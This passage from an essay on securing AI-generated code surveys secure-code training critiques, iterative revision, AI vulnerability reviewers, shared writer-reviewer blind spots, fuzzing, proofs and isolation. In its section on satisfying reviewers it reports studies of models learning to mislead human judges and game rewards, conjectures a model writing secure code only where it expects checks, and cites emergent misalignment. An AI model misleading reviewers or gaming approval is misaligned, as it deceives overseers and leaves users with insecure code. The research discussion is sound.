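Even a well-learned principle has limits. The principle "never trust input" wouldn't have stopped Django's password check from revealing usernames through its timing. Chen and colleagues found that their method did worse when the unsafe decision and its effect were far apart in the program, as when code uses memory that an earlier step released.

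### The Iceberg argument

In the position paper *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) doubt that these methods teach models security at all. They suspect that models learn to match patterns instead, and that the usual tests can't distinguish this from understanding.

Much of their case concerns measurement. Teams often test security and function on separate problems, so a model can score well on security by writing code that does nothing. They cite a test in which 71.91% of SVEN's code counted as secure, but only 29.14% was both secure and functional. Teams also use different tasks and analysers, so an 80% score in one paper can't be compared with 80% in another. Some test problems may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. And most experiments use small models, so the results may not apply to the large ones people use.

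In one of their examples, SVEN wrote a login function that takes a token from the visitor and passes it to `cPickle.loads`, a Python function that turns stored data back into objects. An attacker could craft a token that runs code on the server. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the flaw, but CodeQL missed it because it failed to trace the data inside a `try` block. He and Vechev reported a clear held-out gain on this weakness type, unsafe deserialisation, and they measured it with CodeQL. The example is a reason to doubt the exact figure, though one case can't show how much of the gain was real.

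Tessa and colleagues' other example is weaker. When they reworded a request in the style of a student's question, the secure share of SafeCoder's code fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they call minor sensitivity. In earlier work, He and Vechev reworded an SQL injection task in many ways, and SVEN's code stayed 100% secure according to CodeQL. SVEN had been trained on that type of weakness, so the result shows robustness to wording but doesn't test transfer to untrained types.

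SecPI best answers the Iceberg argument. Its tests run the code, check that it works, and then attack it, so a model can't pass by avoiding an analyser's patterns or writing an empty function. The models were pretrained before the benchmarks came out, so they are unlikely to have memorised the answers. They have 14 to 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in the older experiments, though still fewer than the leading commercial models. Improvement under those conditions, and on held-out types, is hard to explain as a measurement artefact.

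I think this reply rebuts the claim that the gains are illusory, but it doesn't address Tessa and colleagues' further point that security depends on the worst case. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and after training with SecPI, QwQ 32B still failed to give a correct and secure answer 38% of the time.

### Corrections that add flaws

A correction can remove one flaw and introduce another. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt, using five models, four programming languages and ten unfinished programs, each designed to test one type of weakness. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses, and every method could eliminate SQL injection.

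Both fine-tuning and prompting sometimes added new weaknesses. The most common was improper input validation (CWE-20), often because the model had added inadequate checks. A reviewer who looked only for the original flaw would count such a fix as a success, and the original and revised programs could then become a training example.

The fine-tuning results are probably better than they would be on new programs, because the team trained the models on secure ways to complete the same ten programs it used in the test. Models can therefore learn the right answers to particular exercises, but the team didn't test them on types of error left out of training.

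Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, found that code became less secure when a model revised it repeatedly. They started with ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had judged secure, then asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, with no human changes in between. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

This experiment used prompts and involved no retraining, so it doesn't show what feedback training does to a model. The increase also depended on what the researchers asked for:

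| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code, with no further direction | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Adding features creates more places for flaws. It's more worrying that the model introduced 38 vulnerabilities into code that had started out clean when it was asked to improve security. About a fifth of these involved cryptography, for example when the model replaced a standard library function with its own version.

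In one case, a general request to improve the program led to the flaw in the shop's search page. The original program used placeholders in its database queries. By the second round, GPT-4o had simplified the queries and removed the placeholders, and by the fourth it was building queries by pasting text together.

More specific feedback gives better results. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five open models write code for 1,404 tasks and revise it three times. Before each revision, the model received its earlier attempts and an analyser's findings about them. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, mostly in the first round.

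That gain of 8.7 points is the number of repairs (programs that went from insecure to secure) minus the number of regressions (programs that went from secure to insecure), as Datta and colleagues define them. Counting the two separately is useful because a small net gain can hide many new flaws. But the same analyser supplied the feedback and graded the result, so a revision that replaced a known flaw with one outside the analyser's rules would count as a repair.

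### Learning to satisfy the reviewer

Training on approved code can make an unseen flaw more common even when reviewers do their job well. Suppose that out of every 100 functions a model writes, 60 are secure, 30 have a flaw that reviewers recognise, and 10 have one that they don't. The reviewers reject 30 functions and approve 70. If training makes the model's output match the approved code, the results are:

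| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 60% | 86% |
| Flaw that reviewers recognise | 30% | 0% |
| Flaw that they don't recognise | 10% | 14% |

The model's code is much more secure overall, so the training was worth doing. But the unseen flaw has become more common, and reviewers now find nothing wrong, so another round of the same review wouldn't change anything. Real training is less clear-cut than this invented example, and correcting other flaws could also make the unseen one less common.

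With reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to write insecure code that gets past a reviewer, because code that only looks secure scores as well as secure code. Le and colleagues saw this with automated judges, when their smaller model's reward kept rising while its real performance fell.

An early study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used human judges to test the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. After this training, people with a few minutes to check each answer approved the models' work more often, but the work was no more likely to be correct. On programming problems, the rate at which people accepted wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. Some of the wrong programs had become harder to read while still passing the evaluators' tests.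 Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The study measured correctness, and security would probably be harder to judge in a few minutes, since insecure code often works.

A model might also come to treat approval as a goal in itself. It would then write secure code only where it expected reviewers to check.

More varied training wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Developers would vary the training to teach general security principles, such as handling input carefully, that are useful in many settings. But seeking approval might also be useful in many settings, so variety could strengthen both. Which one it strengthens more may depend on how often reviewers approve insecure code, though all of this is conjecture.

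Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The experiment used only insecure examples, so it doesn't show that a few missed flaws in a large training set would have a similar effect. It does show that training on code can have effects that reviewing the code alone wouldn't reveal.

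## Which checks can find a flaw that nobody has described?

AI reviewers and checks that look for harmful effects instead of known mistakes can both find flaws that nobody has described. In 2026, AI reviewers found thousands of vulnerabilities that people and tools had missed, some for decades, although the published ones seem to belong to familiar types. Checks on effects can stop a flaw that no reviewer would recognise, but only if someone has decided which effects to forbid.

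To find a flaw in the shop's search page, a static analyser needs a description of the mistake, such as a visitor's text reaching a database query uncleaned. A test of effects needs only a description of the harm, such as one customer seeing another customer's orders. Hardly anyone could have described the mistake before 1998, but any shopkeeper could have described the harm. An AI reviewer may need neither description, since someone can just ask it to look for security problems.

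### From planted bugs to real ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Much of the training used bugs that people had inserted on purpose, so they knew what the model should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone.

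Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also had trouble with false alarms. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, models such as GPT-4 raised too many to be useful when they only read the code. Agents did much better because they could write a test case, run it, and drop any suspected bug they couldn't reproduce. In short instructions, Mozilla essentially told the agent that a certain part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case.

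Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla had already tested much of this code by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. One bug was 20 years old. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, occurred only with a table of more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting, which together overflowed a 16-bit number.

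Anthropic has also used its models to search other open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The firms rejected 5.8% of the findings they checked. But they had checked only about one in six findings, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without this check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix.

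Mythos Preview identified real vulnerabilities more reliably than it rated their severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger then listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry if it duplicates a known issue or if someone edits its details. Garrity's example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a better reason for caution. Its maintainers received five findings: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug, and three false alarms.

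OpenAI has published less about the accuracy of its own review tool, Codex Security. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 1.2 million code changes. It says false positives fell by more than half during testing, but doesn't give a rate. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

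OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a related project in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checked every finding before reporting it, because the models "produce a high volume of false positives". OpenAI's researchers also confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD that was 23 years old.

### New instances of old types

Apart from the duplicates, these findings are new instances, because nobody had reported them before. Some also look like new forms. In one of Mozilla's examples, a process that handles web pages could send a special value meaning "not a number" to a more trusted process, which would wrongly treat it as a reference to an object. Confusing one kind of data with another is an old weakness, but a reviewer might not think to look for it there.

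None of the published findings clearly belongs to a new class of flaw. Anthropic lists 95 public CVE records from its search and labels 65 of them as types of memory error, such as writing outside the space set aside for data or using memory after releasing it. The rest include SQL injection and failures to check certificates properly. Only one record is labeled "other", and its description is "Stack-buffer-overflow", one of the oldest types of flaw.

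These labels, like CWE headings, could put an unusual flaw under a familiar name. Another 135 CVE records from the search weren't yet public. The searches may also favour known types of flaw. Mozilla's severity ratings rely on symptoms such as those reported by AddressSanitizer, which detects misuse of memory. The Trail of Bits project also used variant analysis, starting from past CVEs.

### What AI reviewers miss

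Researchers can't tell from a count of findings how many flaws the reviewers missed, so they need code with flaws they already know about. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used real vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where they work. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had found these vulnerabilities, and developers had since fixed them.

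Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had three models review code changes that had introduced a flaw and, in a separate task, search the project as it stood just before the fix. They didn't tell the models what the flaw was or whether there was one.

| Model | Flaws found in the original change (of 40) | Flaws found in the project (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
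| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few flaws, most differences between the models could be due to chance, although GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in the first column is too large to be explained that way. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. The study didn't measure false alarms.

Some of the misses resemble those of human reviewers. Sonnet 4.6 noticed that one piece of code bypassed an authorisation check but described it only as an unconventional approach. GPT-5.5 worked out from the same code that a stranger could perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files.

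GPT-5.5 reported nothing in three readings of a file that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably found this flaw. A second model can therefore catch some flaws that the first one misses. But people had eventually found every flaw in this study, so the results don't show how well the models would detect flaws that people never find.

### Blind spots that writer and reviewer share

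If a language model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, both may have learned the same wrong idea of what safe code looks like. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, acknowledges this risk for models of the same family.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows how to measure the problem. For each task, let b be the chance that the writer produces a certain flaw and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two fail independently on any given task, then:

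```
share of tasks where the flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance(b, t)
```

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the writer are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The writer produces the flaw in 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses it 20% of the time in easy tasks and 60% in hard ones. The averages are 20% and 40%, and multiplying them gives a predicted escape rate of 8%. The actual rate is 10%. Ghanem's measure of shared failure is the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate, here 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the writer and reviewer failed independently.

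Ghanem says nobody has measured this across writing, defending and attacking software together, but there are direct measurements for writing. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program. This time, five agent systems using various models wrote it in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial test then ran on a million random inputs.

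Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't eliminate the shared failures.

Still, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A larger study of twelve models, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), also found shared failures. According to Ghanem's summary, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

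Both studies measured whether programs gave the right answers, not whether they were secure. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined security by having one agent write code and four others review it over several rounds. This reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities but made some more common. Mixing models from different developers didn't solve the problem.

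Tests can share the mistakes of the code's writer too. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. A developer can get this benefit by asking the model for the tests first.

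More encouragingly, models can often recognise the flaws they write. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 of their own programs that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and they recognised 70 as vulnerable. This figure doesn't show how often they would also reject safe code. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed far more bugs in human code than in model code.

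Review by a second model often helps, but not always. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of errors, while two reviews by the same model caught 42.7%. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's success rate on programming problems by 18.1 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's work worse. A reviewer's skill can evidently matter as much as its independence.

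Models also tend to favour their own work. Ghanem cites a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised their own writing and scored it higher than people did. This is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own code.

The overlap is too large for a clean AI review to count as independent confirmation, but the review is still worth having because the overlap is only partial. None of these studies measured the overlap for a new class of flaw.

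### Testing for harm

Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement avoid some of this overlap. An exploit test attacks the running program and looks for a forbidden result. For the shop, it might log in as Ana, try thousands of strange searches, and fail the page if another customer's order appears. This could expose a flaw that nobody had named, but only if one of the searches triggered it. Le and colleagues used similar attacks as training rewards.

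Fuzzing usually needs even less preparation because the forbidden effect is a crash or a misuse of memory. It can find unfamiliar ways to cause either, but in Ghanem's words, "a fuzzer finds what crashes, not what quietly leaks". It wouldn't detect that the shop's page was showing Ana everybody's orders unless someone added a test for that.

Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, the finalists' automated testing and repair systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and fixed 11 of them.

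Another method is to compare several programs that should behave identically and investigate any difference. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to set up such comparisons in days instead of weeks or months. Nobody has to specify the correct output in advance, but the method fails if all the programs make the same mistake, as many did in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

### Proving that harm is impossible

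Testing checks only the inputs that a person or tool tries. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. If the proof and its assumptions hold, no flaw can make the program violate that specification, even a kind of flaw that nobody has described.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core part of an operating system). Its developers proved that its code follows its specification, but as Ghanem notes, the proof relies on assumptions about the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions), the hardware and the start-up code. A proof also doesn't cover effects that the specification leaves out. For example, one could prove that Django's password check always gives the right answer without noticing that its timing reveals usernames.

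*Broken by Default* shows that a proof can find flaws that pattern matching misses. CodeQL, which relies on pattern matching, raised no alert on any of 90 programs that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable. But the comparison favours the mathematical tool, because it includes only flaws that this tool had found.

Proofs are also becoming easier to use with generated code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes Astrogator, a system that compares a program with a formal statement of what the user wants. In a test with 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The user still had to confirm that the formal statement matched what they wanted.

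### Limiting what a program can do

Some protections work without finding the flaw. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python have rules that prevent most programs from reading or writing memory they shouldn't. Their designers decide once which effects to forbid, and the protection applies to every program that follows the rules. Such a language could have prevented most of the 65 memory errors in Anthropic's list, even if nobody had known about the mistakes behind them.

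Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. But these languages don't prevent SQL injection or missing permission checks. The shop's `find_orders` function is insecure even though it is written in Python, which is memory-safe.

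A package allow-list is a list of the packages that developers and agents may install. The installer blocks everything else, including malware published under a name that a model has just invented, even if nobody has recognised the malware or predicted the name.

The list can't help if someone approves a malicious package by mistake, or if an attacker takes over an approved one. It also doesn't catch invented functions such as `createCipherGCM`, because the program imports a real module. Someone has to maintain the list by examining each new package that a project needs. Softjourn's rule about checking recommended packages served the same purpose.

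Isolation reduces the damage from unknown flaws by limiting what each part of a running program can reach, but it can't forbid anything the program needs to do. If the shop's search page connects to the database through an account that can only read orders, an attacker can't use SQL injection there to delete them. But because the page needs to read orders, the attacker can still read every customer's orders unless the database also restricts each customer to their own.

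Firefox provides evidence that limits like these work. Outside researchers had reported several attacks that escaped from the restricted processes that run web pages by changing prototypes, which are shared templates for JavaScript objects. Mozilla responded by making those templates unchangeable by default in the more trusted process, rather than fixing only the individual flaws. Mozilla later read the AI agents' logs and found many attempts to escape in the same way, which the new limit had blocked.

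The barriers can also have flaws. One of the bugs Mozilla published was in RLBox, its system for isolating third-party libraries. RLBox didn't properly check some values as they moved from the untrusted side to the trusted one.

### The case for security by construction

Livshits argues against relying on AI reviewers and AI attackers to protect AI-written code. The most dangerous flaws often lie behind a long chain of unusual conditions, and any search has a limited budget, so failing to find a flaw may only mean the search never reached it. An attacker can concentrate on one program for as long as it takes, perhaps with a better model. Code that survives today's attacks may fail against later models.

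Livshits prefers to prevent insecure code while the model is writing it. A fixed rule could add a bounds check whenever a program reads from a list, or clean any text that goes into a web page. Such rules are hard to apply when a model writes from left to right, because unfinished code may not show whether the program will clean the text later. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which can work on the whole program at once.

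This approach seems practical for many common flaws, since Livshits notes that most vulnerability fixes change only a line or two in one place. The rule about lists would prevent reads beyond the end of a list, whatever caused them. But the rule about web pages covers only a destination already known to be dangerous. A similar rule in 1997 might not have changed the shop's database query. Local rules also wouldn't easily catch the 11 unprotected handlers, since no single line was at fault. Livshits argues for the proposed system but doesn't test it.

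More fundamentally, a specification can itself be wrong or incomplete. If a clinic's specification says that all staff may open patient records, a perfect proof will confirm that a nurse can read the file of a patient in another ward. The program meets the specification, but the clinic may still have a serious privacy problem. Ghanem argues that no check against a specification can settle whether the specification is right. Ron and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when some of their agents failed because a rule about angles was ambiguous.

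Livshits accepts part of this objection. Systems such as Astrogator need a person to review specifications and resolve unclear cases, but people who vibe code tend to accept whatever the model produces. A protection that depends on their careful approval may be weak in practice.

### What this leaves for human reviewers

People still have to decide what must never happen. A model can suggest that nurses should see only their own patients' records, but the clinic has to decide whether that rule is right and what should happen in an emergency. Those decisions require knowing the clinic more than knowing the types of weakness. Similarly, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that people still need to check what model-written tests treat as correct behaviour.

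Reviewers' other job is to judge the many findings that tools now produce. They must decide whether each finding is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and how much harm it could do. Anthropic says that human checking limits how quickly it can report vulnerabilities, and more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious.

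Judging a demonstrated flaw is often easier than discovering one. If a tool showed that a search for a lamp returned every customer's orders, even a reviewer who had never heard of SQL injection would know something was wrong. The reviewer could reject the code, and the developer could train the model on that judgement, even before anyone had named the flaw. This works less well when the harm is hard to see, as with the response times of Django's password check.
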